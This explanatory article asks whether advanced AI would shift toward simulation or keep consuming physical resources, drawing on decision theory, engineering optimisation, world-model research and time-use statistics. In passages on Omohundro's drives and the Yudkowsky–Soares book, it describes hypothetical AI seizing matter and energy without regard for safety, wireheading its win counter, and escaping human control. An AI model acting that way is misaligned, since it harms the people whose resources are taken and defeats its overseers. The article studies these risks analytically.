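# How advanced AI systems might divide resources between physical and simulated activity

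## What does it mean to divide resources between physical and simulated activity?

The question of how advanced AI systems might divide resources between physical and simulated activity concerns the long-run behaviour of machines that equal or surpass people at most tasks. Some writers expect intelligence to shift from matter towards computation as it grows, so that a very capable AI would have little use for farmland, rivers or cities. Others answer that computers are made of matter and run on energy, so even an AI that cared only about simulated things would need mines, power stations and physical space. The argument goes back at least to the 1990s and draws on economics, decision theory, evolutionary speculation and the physics of computing. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same term for different measures.

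### Physical and simulated activity

Physical activity is work that acts directly on matter outside the computer, such as mining ore, pouring concrete, moving freight, or testing a drug on living tissue. Simulated activity is computation that models a world or takes place within a simulated one, and that world may be a copy of ours or invented. Examples include a weather forecast and a battle in an online game.

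The distinction between physical and simulated activity is not always clear. Payroll software does neither, since it moves no matter and doesn't model a world in any interesting sense. A warehouse robot does both within a second when its software predicts what will happen if the gripper closes and then closes it. Some writers also define simulation much more broadly. Cannell (2010), in *Dreams of AIXI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, treated thought itself as a form of simulation. In the comments, he described how the reader's own computer began as a rough idea in somebody's brain, then became a computer model, then a far more detailed simulation near the molecular level, and then a series of physical prototypes. This describes engineering well, but if all thought is defined as simulation, any machine that thinks a great deal would count as mostly simulating, whatever its physical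 effects.

Cannell's chain ends with an object on a desk, so it is an example of simulation as a means, which people use to predict, plan, train or design for the physical world. An engineer might test a bridge design in software by adding lorries and wind to the model until something fails, then change the drawing and try again. If nobody ever builds the bridge, most of that effort is wasted. In simulation as an end, people value simulated events or experiences for their own sake. Someone who lives in a virtual town, with a house and neighbours there, already has what they wanted, even if nobody ever builds a physical town.

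An observer can't tell from the code alone which of the two is going on. The same flight simulator can train an airline pilot and amuse a hobbyist. The two uses differ in how much they depend on real aircraft. If real aircraft disappeared, the pilot's training would become pointless, but the hobbyist could carry on much as before.

Simulation as a means and simulation as an end affect resources very differently. Simulation as a means can reduce the number of physical trials, such as tests of bridges, but it serves physical projects, and design that takes fewer resources may lead to more building. Simulation as an end can replace a physical thing entirely. A forecast that some future AI will "live mostly in simulation" could refer to either, but it describes what the system values only if simulation is an end.

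### What "digital" refers to

Both kinds of simulation run on hardware. The virtual town is stored as electric charge in memory chips, which sit in servers in a building with a grid connection and a cooling plant. The building and its equipment depend in turn on chip factories and copper mines. Digital activity is therefore a use of physical resources, roughly as agriculture is a use of land.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) said that anything an agent does, whether computational or physical, takes space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy in a form that can do useful work. Better hardware changes the proportions of these resources but still needs all of them. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for a mechanical computer about 400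 nanometres across that would perform a billion arithmetic operations a second on 60 nanowatts. Ten billion of these machines would fit into about a cubic millimetre, but on those figures they would draw 600 watts, so Omohundro expected the finished device to be somewhat bigger to get rid of its heat. This was a paper design, but it illustrates how a computer can be tiny and still need as much power as a household. Physics also sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, on the heat released by erasing one bit of information.

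### Three measures

People who claim that activity is "moving into the virtual" may mean any of three quantities. The share of activity is the fraction of everything done, counted in hours or operations, that is simulated. The share of spending is the fraction of the budget spent on simulated activity. The total physical footprint is all the matter, energy, land and equipment that an activity uses, including what its computers need. Most of the confusion comes from treating the footprint, which is an amount, like the shares, which are ratios.

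Suppose an AI-run company splits its working hours evenly between physical and simulated tasks. A physical hour always uses 10 kilowatt-hours and costs $20. A simulated hour initially uses 1 kilowatt-hour and costs $1, but better chips later reduce this to half a kilowatt-hour and 20 cents. The company might then develop in either of two directions.

| | At the start | Later, if simulation is added on top | Later, if simulation replaces physical work |
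|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hours | 100 | 120 | 10 |
| Simulated hours | 100 | 11,880 | 990 |
| Simulated share of activity | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Simulated share of spending | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Energy used (kWh) | 1,100 | 7,140 | 595 |

In the middle column, simulation has risen to 99% of activity, and the company's energy use has grown about six and a half times even though each simulated hour uses half the energy it used to. Its physical work has also grown, by a fifth. In the right-hand column, the shares are the same but energy use has fallen by almost half. The two later companies differ only in size, one being twelve times the other, and shares don't measure size. If a company runs P physical hours and S simulated hours, which use p and s units of energy per hour, the simulated share of activity is S/(P + S) and total energy use is pP + sS. Doubling both P and S doubles energy use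 but leaves the share unchanged.

The simulated share is much lower in the spending row than in the activity row because simulated hours became so cheap. Nearly all of the company's hours were simulated, but half its money still went to physical activity.

Energy is used here as a proxy for the whole physical footprint, although parts of that footprint can change independently. Cannell guessed that runaway growth of machine intelligence on Earth might capture a big part of the available solar energy, though perhaps less than living things capture if fusion supplied some of the power. He also expected it to need only a small fraction of the planet's mass, probably less than people use now. Machine intelligence could therefore use relatively little mass and still take much of the sunlight that crops need.

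### What would decide the division

Omohundro also gave "dividing resources" an exact economic meaning, which he called the Resource Balance Principle. In his simplest example, two programs share a fixed amount of memory. If one would speed up more than the other from a little more memory, moving that memory to it makes the pair faster overall. This should continue until both would gain equally from a little more. He applied the same reasoning to the sizes of the heart and lungs in a body, and to the parts of a company.

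Suppose a system has resources R. It puts x into physical activity and the rest into simulation, and gets value f(x) from the first and g(R − x) from the second. If each use has diminishing returns and both receive something, the best split is the one where f′(x) = g′(R − x), so that the last unit of resources adds the same value in either use. That split depends on the system's goals, which determine what counts as value, and on its technology, which determines how much value a unit of resources produces.

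A small physical share doesn't imply a small physical total. Suppose returns are logarithmic, with f(x) = ln x for physical activity and g(R − x) = 99 ln(R − x) for simulated activity. The system puts 1% of its resources into physical activity however large R is, so if R grows tenfold, the amount used physically does too. It therefore matters a good deal whether a system only reallocates the resources it has or also seeks more.

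### Two claims that can both be true

Omohundro thought an advanced AI system would both replace physical things with virtual ones and seek more physical resources. He described several "drives", economic pressures that act on a system with almost any goal unless its designers build in something to oppose them. One is efficiency, and he said its effects included a "tremendous economic pressure to convert things from being physical to being virtual", a trend he disliked. Another is acquisition, the pressure to obtain more matter, energy and space.

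These two correspond closely to the claims at issue. The first claim, the inward shift, is that growing intelligence moves value and effort from physical to simulated activity, so it concerns proportions. The second is that advanced AI would repurpose matter, energy or land, turning it from its present use to an AI system's own use, on a scale that matters to people. Repurposing therefore concerns amounts, and who was using those resources before. The company in the table's middle column would bear out both claims if its extra electricity had previously gone to a town.

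Omohundro's favourite example was a machine whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. A game played in memory is as much a game of chess as one played on a wooden board, and it uses far fewer resources, so it is more efficient for the machine to play in software. But more computers would allow more games, and computers need material and power. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," Omohundro told his audience. It would want a spaceship because most of the resources are in space.

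Playing in software differs from wireheading, which means obtaining the signal that stands for success without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the wireheading chess machine plays no games and just increases its win counter. He thought a goal referring to real wins rather than the counter would avoid this.

Chess is also an easy case for the shift toward simulation, because the game loses nothing by being virtual. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises the efficiency drive as leading an AI to replace desired physical events with simulations "as much as possible". That qualifier matters because some goals require physical events. A system whose goal is for lorries to cross a river can simulate bridges, but it still needs a real one to be built.

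An AI system's growing use of physical resources need not come at anyone's expense. The system might draw on starlight that nobody was using, and Omohundro allowed that designers could try to give systems goals with built-in limits on resource use. But a preference for simulation would not by itself ensure that advanced AI leaves people what they need. Its total resource use would also have to stay small or be limited to resources people don't need.

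### A short history of the question

Before most of the later literature existed, the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed both that intelligent machines would turn inward and that they would use up nature to do it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1995) wrote that they would work on an ever smaller and faster scale "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought".

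The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations develop towards ever smaller and denser computation instead of spreading through space. Williams (2022), in *Episode 3*, traces it to a 2002 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, was discussing that paper on a mailing list by June of that year. Smart (2012) gave the fullest statement of the hypothesis in *The transcension hypothesis*, and he still held to it in *The Goodness of the Universe*, where he wrote that "our destiny is density, and dematerialization" (Smart, 2021).

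Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 moved the discussion from civilisations to individual AI systems. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists "the virtualization of the physical" among the results of efficiency and "rapid physical expansion" among the results of acquisition, without suggesting that they conflict. The better-known sequel, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), opens with the warning that even a chess robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

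Cannell's 2010 post started instead from the simulation argument. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, had argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations will run hardly any simulations of their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Cannell argued against the second option, holding that any powerful intelligence will run a great many simulations whatever its goals, because predicting the world and simulating it are the same thing. He considered it irrelevant whether such minds would simulate for entertainment, so his claim is about simulation as a means to an end.

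In an essay published no later than May 2015, Zeljko Svedic argued that an advanced AI would not bother with people because its goals would probably take it to the Arctic and then to the stars. This summary comes from a hostile reply, World of Weird Things' *Would an Artificial Superintelligence Just Leave Humanity Alone?* (2015), which objects that Svedic, like the people he was answering, left out the humans who design such machines and are responsible for them.

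The most recent statement of the opposing view is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The website's answer to the question *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?* is that the digital realm doesn't exist apart from physical infrastructure, and that an AI would use matter and energy to build more computing hardware, cool it, and send out probes to collect more matter and energy. The answer leaves open whether an AI would care about the physical world for its own sake.

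## When does an AI system gain more by simulating than by acting?

When an AI system simulates only to achieve a physical goal, how much it simulates depends on how much the simulations improve its choices and how many resources they use compared with physical trials.

### The value of a computation

According to decision theory, a system should run a simulation if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the computing the simulation uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, which Matheson extended to computations in 1968. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it in 1968 as a way to control a chess program's search.

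Suppose a company must choose between two factory designs. The old one will earn $500,000 for certain. The new one is equally likely to earn $1 million or nothing, so it also earns $500,000 on average. A simulation can predict whether the new design will succeed, and it is right 80% of the time. If it predicts success, the new design's expected earnings rise to $800,000, and the company picks it. If it predicts failure, they fall to $200,000, and the company keeps the old one. The two predictions are equally likely, so running the simulation raises the company's expected earnings from $500,000 to $650,000. The simulation is therefore worth running if it costs less than $150,000.

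The net value of simulating is E[max E(U(a) | y)] − max E(U(a)) − cost, where U(a) is the value of action a and y is the simulation's result. The first term is the value the system can expect if it chooses after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. The second is the value it can expect if it chooses now.

A simulation can be informative and still be worthless for making a decision. If the old factory earned $900,000, one good verdict on the new design would not make the company switch, because it would raise the new design's expected earnings to only $800,000. The company would learn as much about the new design as before, but it would build the old one whatever the verdict. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) constructs problems in which the most informative computation yields only a tiny fraction of the best available improvement in the decision.

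Two simulations might still be worth running in the $900,000 case. If their errors are independent, two good results raise the new design's chance of success to 94% and its value to about $941,000. Running both is then worth about $14,000 before costs, even though running only one is worth nothing. Hay and colleagues point out that a system that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one to change its decision.

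They also proved that the average number of computations an optimal system runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the original factory example, perfect information is worth $250,000, because the company could choose the new design exactly when it would earn $1 million. If a simulation costs $10,000, the company should run no more than 25 on average. If the price falls to $100, the limit rises to 2,500, but average spending still can't exceed $250,000. In an individual case, even an optimal system can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth if the evidence stays evenly balanced for a long time.

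Cheaper computing can greatly increase the number of simulations a system runs. But if the system simulates in order to choose between physical projects, the amount at stake in that choice still limits how much it is worth spending on simulation. A very large simulation budget is justified only if the projects are also very large. This limit doesn't apply to simulations run for their own sake, because their value doesn't depend on informing a decision.

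Simulating and acting also differ in the consequences of failure. Hay and colleagues observe that the resources a simulation uses usually don't depend on how good or bad the simulated action is. A simulated crash takes about as much computing time as a simulated safe landing, so simulation has its biggest advantage where real mistakes are disastrous. But acting can produce direct benefits as well as information. A farmer who plants a trial field learns about the seed and also gets a crop. Tuisov leaves such cases out of his theory, which covers only computations whose value comes through the final decision. A system deciding whether to simulate or act would have to include direct benefits, such as the crop, in its comparison.

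### Cheap tests and expensive tests

Engineers can usually combine simulation with physical tests. Multi-fidelity optimisation is a family of methods for doing this, where "fidelity" means how closely a test matches the real thing. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the usual approach as exploring widely with low-fidelity approximations and saving high-fidelity tests, which take more resources, for correcting the approximations' biases and refining the search around the most promising designs.

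The method uses a statistical model to predict how good each untested design is and how uncertain each prediction is. The model also estimates how results from the cheap test relate to results from the expensive one, so each cheap result updates the predictions for the expensive test. At every step, the method picks a design and a type of test, taking cost into account. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) sets the cost of an expensive test at 1 and that of a cheap one at a small fraction ρ, and requires the total to stay within a budget. It scores a search by the best design found in the expensive tests, so a design that looks good only in the cheap test doesn't count.

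A simple example shows how this affects the balance between physical and simulated activity. Suppose there are 1,000 designs, of which 10 work. A physical test uses 1,000 units of resources and always gives the right answer. A simulation uses 1 unit, and the simulator passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones.

If a company has 1,000 designs, 10 of which work, and tests them physically in random order, it needs 91 tests on average to find one that works. The 10 working designs split the other 990 into 11 gaps with an average length of 90, and the first success comes right after the first gap. For N designs with K that work, the average is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which here is 1,001/11.

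Suppose the company simulates all 1,000 designs first. About 9 good designs and 99 bad ones pass, which leaves 108. By the same formula, the company needs about 11 physical tests (109/10). If the simulator passed only 1% of bad designs, about 19 designs would remain and two physical tests would usually be enough.

| | No simulation | Simulator passes 10% of bad designs | Simulator passes 1% of bad designs |
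|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average physical tests to first success | 91 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Total cost (units) | 91,000 | 11,900 | 2,990 |
| Simulated share of trials | 0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Physical share of spending | 100% | 92% | 67% |

With the first simulator, nearly 99% of trials are simulated, but 92% of the money still goes to physical tests. A much better simulator lowers the physical share of spending to two thirds. Even a perfect one would leave it at half, because the company would pay 1,000 units for the simulations and 1,000 to confirm the winner physically.

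The company could also run fewer simulations by simulating designs one at a time and physically testing each one that passes. It would then need about 100 simulations on average to find a success. With the first simulator, the total cost would fall to about 11,000 units, 99% of it for physical tests.

Whether simulation reduces physical testing depends on what the company does with its savings. If it wants one working design, it runs 11 physical tests instead of 91. If it keeps spending 91,000 units and screens new batches of 1,000 designs, it gets between seven and eight working designs but still runs about 83 physical tests, and it may then want to build all of the working designs.

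The example favors simulation in one respect, because it assumes the simulator's error rates are known. In real engineering, the errors often have a common cause. If a simulator passes bad designs by chance, running it twice and requiring two passes cuts false passes from 10% to 1%, though it also rejects a few more good designs. But a second run gives the same wrong answer if the simulator passes bad designs because nobody included corrosion in the model.

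Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, looked for the point at which a cheap test stops being worth using. They varied the cost of the cheap test relative to the expensive one and how well its results tracked the expensive results, measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. They then scored optimisation that uses both tests against ordinary optimisation that uses only the expensive test. A positive score means that using both was cheaper, and a negative score means that it did worse.

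On two standard mathematical test problems, combining a cheap test with an expensive one gave best scores of 0.53 and 0.33 when the cheap test had a tenth of the price and an R² above 0.9. When the researchers raised its price to half that of the expensive test and lowered its R² below 0.75, the advantage disappeared and the scores fell slightly below zero. Mixing cheap and expensive sources also helped in three chemistry and materials problems, with scores from 0.56 to 0.68, but in all three the cheap source was also accurate. One of these problems was to find the most polarisable molecule, where a quick calculation cost about a sixth as much as a measurement. When the researchers artificially made that calculation more expensive and less accurate, one version of the method dropped from positive scores to −1.

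They recommend mixing cheap and expensive tests when the cheap one costs less than about 10% as much as the expensive one and R² is above 0.8. These rules of thumb come from a handful of problems, and R² is hard to know before running any tests. Still, the polarisability result fits the design example well. The method ran about four calculations for every measurement, so measurements made up about a fifth of the trials but, at those prices, about 60% of the spending.

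### Is intelligence itself simulation?

If better simulators were always worth having, a system might simulate more and more as it became more capable. In *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell went further and claimed that thought is itself simulation. He based this claim on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI predicts what will happen next by considering every program that could have produced its observations so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Cannell regarded human thought as a rough approximation of this method. He expected the simulations of real minds to approach the detail of real universes as those minds came closer to the ideal.

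One commenter on the post objected that our universe can't support anything close to this, and isn't even big enough to simulate all possible stars. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, and we can only ever reach a limited amount of matter and time. This weakens the step from AIXI to real machines, though it doesn't refute the idea that intelligence involves prediction. A mind with limited resources has to decide what to leave out, and the shortcuts it uses may not look like smaller versions of AIXI's search.

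Another participant in the discussion thought a more capable system would simulate less. Human programmers run their programs to find faults because reasoning about code is hard for people. On this view, a superintelligence would design programs it could understand and prove that they had the properties it cared about. For example, someone who wants a chess program to follow the rules and win doesn't need to know every move it will make.

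Cannell answered that no general method can predict the output of an arbitrary program faster than running it, and that aircraft designers want to know how a particular wing behaves in particular conditions. His opponent accepted the first point but replied that designers don't pick arbitrary programs. As an example, he posted a few lines of code for adding up a list of numbers, said he had never run the code, and offered $10 for an input that would make it fail. Another reader suggested a circular list, which has no end. That reader had also found the fault by reasoning, so the exchange supported the claim that people can check programs without running them. But it also showed that a proof covers only the cases its assumptions allow.

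By the value-of-information rule, the objector is right that greater intelligence doesn't by itself call for ever more detailed simulations, because extra detail is worth having only if it could change a decision. Proof may well replace some simulation, particularly for software and chips, where designers control the whole system. It would do less for bridges, because a proof that a bridge will stand is about equations, and somebody still has to measure the steel and the soil to find out whether the equations fit. Even if proof did replace much simulation, the AI system would still be computing and would still need those measurements.

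### Waiting for the physical world

Physical tests also take time, and this may matter more to a fast mind. If an AI system runs 1,000 times faster than a person, a physical action that takes one second lasts almost 17 minutes of the system's own time. A cell culture that needs a day to grow would seem to take about two years and nine months.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered how a speedup would affect a society of software minds. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world appears to slow down. If only one agent speeds up, it gets more time to think about each observation but fewer observations for each unit of thinking. Hutter expected its decisions to be better reasoned but less well informed, and he suspected that there is a limit to what any agent can do with limited information.

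Position Space's short blog post *As intelligence scales, so does physics simulation* draws a stronger conclusion from the same mismatch. It argues that as AI solves the easier problems, physical interaction will become the slowest step in the hard ones, making realistic simulation more valuable. This seems plausible, although the post gives no source for its estimate that doing something physically takes at least a million times longer than simulating it. The post also suggests that advanced AI might get bored of the physical world and build simulations to live in. The slowness of physical action doesn't establish this. It gives a fast system with a physical goal a reason to simulate while it waits for results, but not a reason to value simulation as an end.

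A long wait does not always do much harm, since a computer can pause a process or switch to other work. Delay matters more when there is a deadline, a competitor, or a large benefit that arrives only once the test is done. In those cases the system could run physical tests in parallel instead of simulating more. In the design example, a company with one test rig needs about 11 rounds to find a working design among the 108 that passed. With 108 rigs it could finish in one round, but the tests would cost 108,000 units instead of 10,900. A system under time pressure could therefore invest in better simulators or in much more physical equipment, depending on which saves time at a lower cost.

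### Agents that learn in simulated worlds

Some AI systems already do most of their practice inside a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent built to find diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find diamonds, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

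The researchers didn't let Dreamer 4 practise in the game. They started with 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including the players' actions, and trained a world model to predict what would appear on screen after each action. They then taught the agent to imitate successful stretches of play and to recognise when it had completed a task. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected.

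They tested the agent in the actual game over 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. They also trained a general vision-language model to imitate the same recordings, and that agent made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model helped most with the later, harder steps. But the agent found diamonds in only about seven of the 1,000 episodes, which is evidence that the method can work, not that it works reliably.

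Practising in a model can go wrong because an agent that looks for the highest score will also find mistakes in the model that make a bad plan look good. The team took two precautions against this. They left their specially selected clips of successful play out of the world model's training, because a model that saw too many successes would predict too many. They also penalised the agent for straying far from the behaviour in the recordings.

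The researchers tested their model of Minecraft by having a person try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. However, the model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed. Minecraft is also a simulation with fixed rules, so it is probably much easier to predict than a real workshop. The team also trained the model on video of real robots, and people could steer a simulated robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl, but this didn't test whether skills learned in the model would work on a real robot.

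Google DeepMind's Genie models are designed to simulate a wider range of worlds. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presented a model that turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. Scenes stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. The developers placed an existing AI agent, SIMA, in these worlds and gave it goals, but the announcement reports no success rates. They also listed limits that matter for training: agents could perform only a narrow range of actions, the model handled several independent agents at once poorly, and it couldn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

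In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a world model with sound, better physics and more natural human movement than its predecessor. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which a language model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that a robot's developers could rehearse a task before trying it for real. According to news.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind still counts complex physics and spatial accuracy as open research problems, and objects can change their appearance in longer sessions. This is a problem for simulating long tasks, such as stacking boxes for an hour, because the boxes need to stay the same throughout.

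The reality gap is robotics engineers' term for the difference between how things behave in simulation and in reality. One way to narrow it is co-training, in which a robot learns from a mixture of plentiful simulated examples and scarcer real ones. Another is to randomly vary the simulation's friction, lighting or object weights, so that the robot can't rely on one wrong value. *Physical AI*, a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), covers both methods, as well as the use of real data to calibrate simulators and the need to check afterwards whether skills have transferred. These methods use simulation to get more out of each real example, but they still require real examples, and a robot must eventually do the job in the physical world.

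Automated laboratories apply the same idea to science. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result updates the model that chooses the next one. The quick test in such a loop can be physical rather than simulated. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues mention combining quick, low-precision measurements on a benchtop instrument with slower, more precise ones. Automation can keep a laboratory running all night and waste fewer experiments, but it does not shorten a six-hour reaction.

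### What simulation cannot supply

A simulation can surprise its builders, because the consequences of known rules are often hard to foresee, but it can't reveal a law of nature that is missing from its rules. If physicists left an unknown force out of a model, every run would leave it out too, and they would discover the mistake only by comparing the model with a measurement. Hutter thought that discovering new physics would be harder or even impossible in a virtual world. He added that software minds that were cut off from the outside and knew how their own world was computed would already have their theory of everything, so they would have no need to look for one.

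Missing data is a more ordinary problem. A simulator may use the right equations and still lack a measurement, such as how slippery a particular floor is. Hafner and colleagues tested this with a learned model of Minecraft, which has a main world and two other regions that look very different, one of them full of lava. When they trained the model on recordings of the main world alone, it predicted the lava region poorly. When they added video of the other regions, without any record of what the players had pressed, the model recovered about 76% to 80% of the accuracy it gained from having all the action records. So it could apply what it had learned about the controls to a new place, but only after training on video of that place. This suggests that an AI system could sometimes replace expensive physical experiments with cheaper observation, though it would still need cameras or other instruments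 in the world.

Small errors in the starting measurements of a chaotic system grow exponentially, which limits prediction even when the laws are known. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another ten days would need measurements a million times as precise as the original ones. A faster computer doesn't help much, because the error comes from the measurements. An AI system that has to manage something chaotic may do better to watch it closely and act often to correct its course.

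Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed similar limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed factors besides intelligence that determine how useful it can be: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of chaotic or otherwise unpredictable systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected these to hold back even very capable AI at first. Over time, he thought intelligence would find ways around many of them, though never around physical laws. For instance, it could design better experiments or new instruments to collect missing data, though someone would still have to build the instruments.

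## What does human time use show about a move to virtual activity?

People have had a growing choice of virtual activities for decades, and statisticians have recorded how people spend their time. If intelligent beings generally tend to move from physical to virtual activity, some sign of it should appear in those records. Leisure is the most useful category to examine because people choose it largely for its own sake.

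### Two decades of American diaries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with about 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over during 2025. Interviewers asked each person once about the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and recorded every activity and how long it lasted. The first survey in the series, the Bureau's *Time-Use Survey* (2004), covered about 21,000 people in 2003.

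The table below gives average minutes per day in 2003 and 2025. The 2003 figures for everyone's television and socialising come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, which uses a later weighting method to make the years easier to compare. The age rows are approximate because they are simple averages of the groups in the two releases. The first release reported men and women separately, and the second splits the youngest and oldest groups in two.

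| Age | Television | Games and leisure computer use | Socialising in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 15 and over | 155 → 157 | 18 → 37 | 47 → 35 |
| 15–24 | 134 → 107 | 37 → 78 | 61 → 35 |
| 25–34 | 130 → 113 | 17 → 55 | 47 → 35 |
| 35–44 | 132 → 106 | 11 → 26 | 41 → 35 |
| 45–54 | 147 → 136 | 13 → 23 | 43 → 34 |
| 55–64 | 168 → 184 | 14 → 16 | 42 → 40 |
| 65 and over | 233 → 259 | 15 → 27 | 46 → 33 |

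Time on games and computers roughly doubled. The share of leisure time spent on these and television rose from about 56% to 63%, while total leisure stayed close to five hours a day. Leisure did shift towards screens, but slowly for a period in which smartphones and streaming video arrived.

People aged 15 to 24 spent about 41 more minutes a day on games and computers and about 27 fewer watching television, so much of the change was from one screen to another. They also spent about 26 fewer minutes a day socialising. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, mentions smartphones among several trends that sociologists and psychologists think are responsible for the decline. The diaries can't show how much of it is due to phones, because they record what people did and not what they would have done without phones.

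Americans reported sleeping 28 minutes more a day in 2025 than in 2003, a larger increase than for games. They reported spending 22 fewer minutes a day on work and related activities. Eating and drinking took 1.21 hours a day in both years.

Not all of this screen time is simulated activity in the sense used here. A televised football match records a physical event rather than modelling one, as a football video game does. The survey's category for games and computers also includes board games and social media. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported an analysis that divided the 37 minutes into 24 for games and 13 for other computer use. By those figures, the average American spends less than half an hour a day on anything resembling a simulated world, though some people spend many hours and others none.

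### What a diary leaves out

Apart from childcare, the survey records only one activity at a time. If someone scrolls through a phone while watching television and reports television as the main activity, the survey doesn't count the time on the phone. This probably hides a lot of phone use. Telephone calls, mail and e-mail took about 11 minutes a day in both 2003 and 2025, although the category now includes texting and video calls. People who message all day presumably do most of it while doing something else.

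The categories also affect how social the day looks. Socialising includes only face-to-face contact, so playing online with friends is counted under games and a video call to a grandmother under telephone calls. Some of the apparent decline in socialising may be time that moved to those categories.

The survey's largest gap is that it doesn't record how much of anyone's job consists of using simulation as a means to an end. It classifies working time by its purpose, so an engineer who spends eight hours running crash simulations and a roofer who spends eight hours on a roof both appear as working. The survey does show a change in where people work. Of employed people working on a given day, 35% did some of their work at home in 2025, compared with about 19% in 2003. But the use of simulation at work could have grown enormously without changing the diaries at all.

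The newest figures include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. The Bureau gave extra weight to later diaries to fill the gap. The sample is also less than a third of its 2003 size, which makes small changes within one age group unreliable.

### South Korea and Germany

*A longitudinal study on changes in weekend leisure time by age groups* compares weekend time use in five South Korean surveys from 1999 to 2019. Among people aged 20 to 39, time on games and play rose from about 14 minutes a day in 1999 to 31 in 2004, then stayed between 25 and 33 minutes through 2019. Time on media fell from 175 minutes in 1999 to 139 by 2009, then recovered to 169.

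The same group also spent more time on physical leisure, with sport rising from 14 minutes to 26 and cultural tourism from 6 to 22. So a preference for games seems compatible with wanting more physical recreation. The growth in games can also level off for a long time.

Media use has since risen again. *South Koreans are sleeping less, spending more time on screen* (Song, 2025) reports that people in the 2024 survey had an average of 5 hours and 8 minutes of free time a day and spent 2 hours and 43 minutes of it, a little over half, on media. The Asia Business Daily's *Statistics Korea Releases 'Time Use Survey Results'* describes the rise in media use as significant. Sleep averaged 8 hours and 4 minutes, which was 8 minutes less than in 2019 and the first decline since the series began. Americans also spend more time with screens than they did, but they sleep more.

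Germans spent 75 minutes a day on social contact, more than twice the American figure, according to *Time use Survey 2022* from Germany's statistical office, Destatis. But the German category includes electronic communication and the American one doesn't, so the comparison is weak evidence of which country is more sociable. Germans spent another 33 minutes on computers and smartphones, with men averaging 47 minutes and women 19. A similar gap appears among young people. heise online's *Children and teenagers play more than one hour a day* reports that boys aged 10 to 17 spend 1 hour and 46 minutes on screen games, about four times as long as girls. Girls and boys have access to much the same technology, so its quality can't be the only thing that determines how much time people spend on it.

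### Did better games draw young men out of work?

Replacing an hour of television with an hour of gaming changes little outside the home. The inward shift would be stronger if people gave up paid work for virtual activity. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*. Since 2004, American men aged 21 to 30 had moved their leisure towards games and recreational computing, and their working hours had fallen by more than those of older men or women.

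Better games may lead some people to work less, but people who lose their jobs also have more time for games. The economists therefore needed to estimate how much gaming would have risen simply because young men had more free time.

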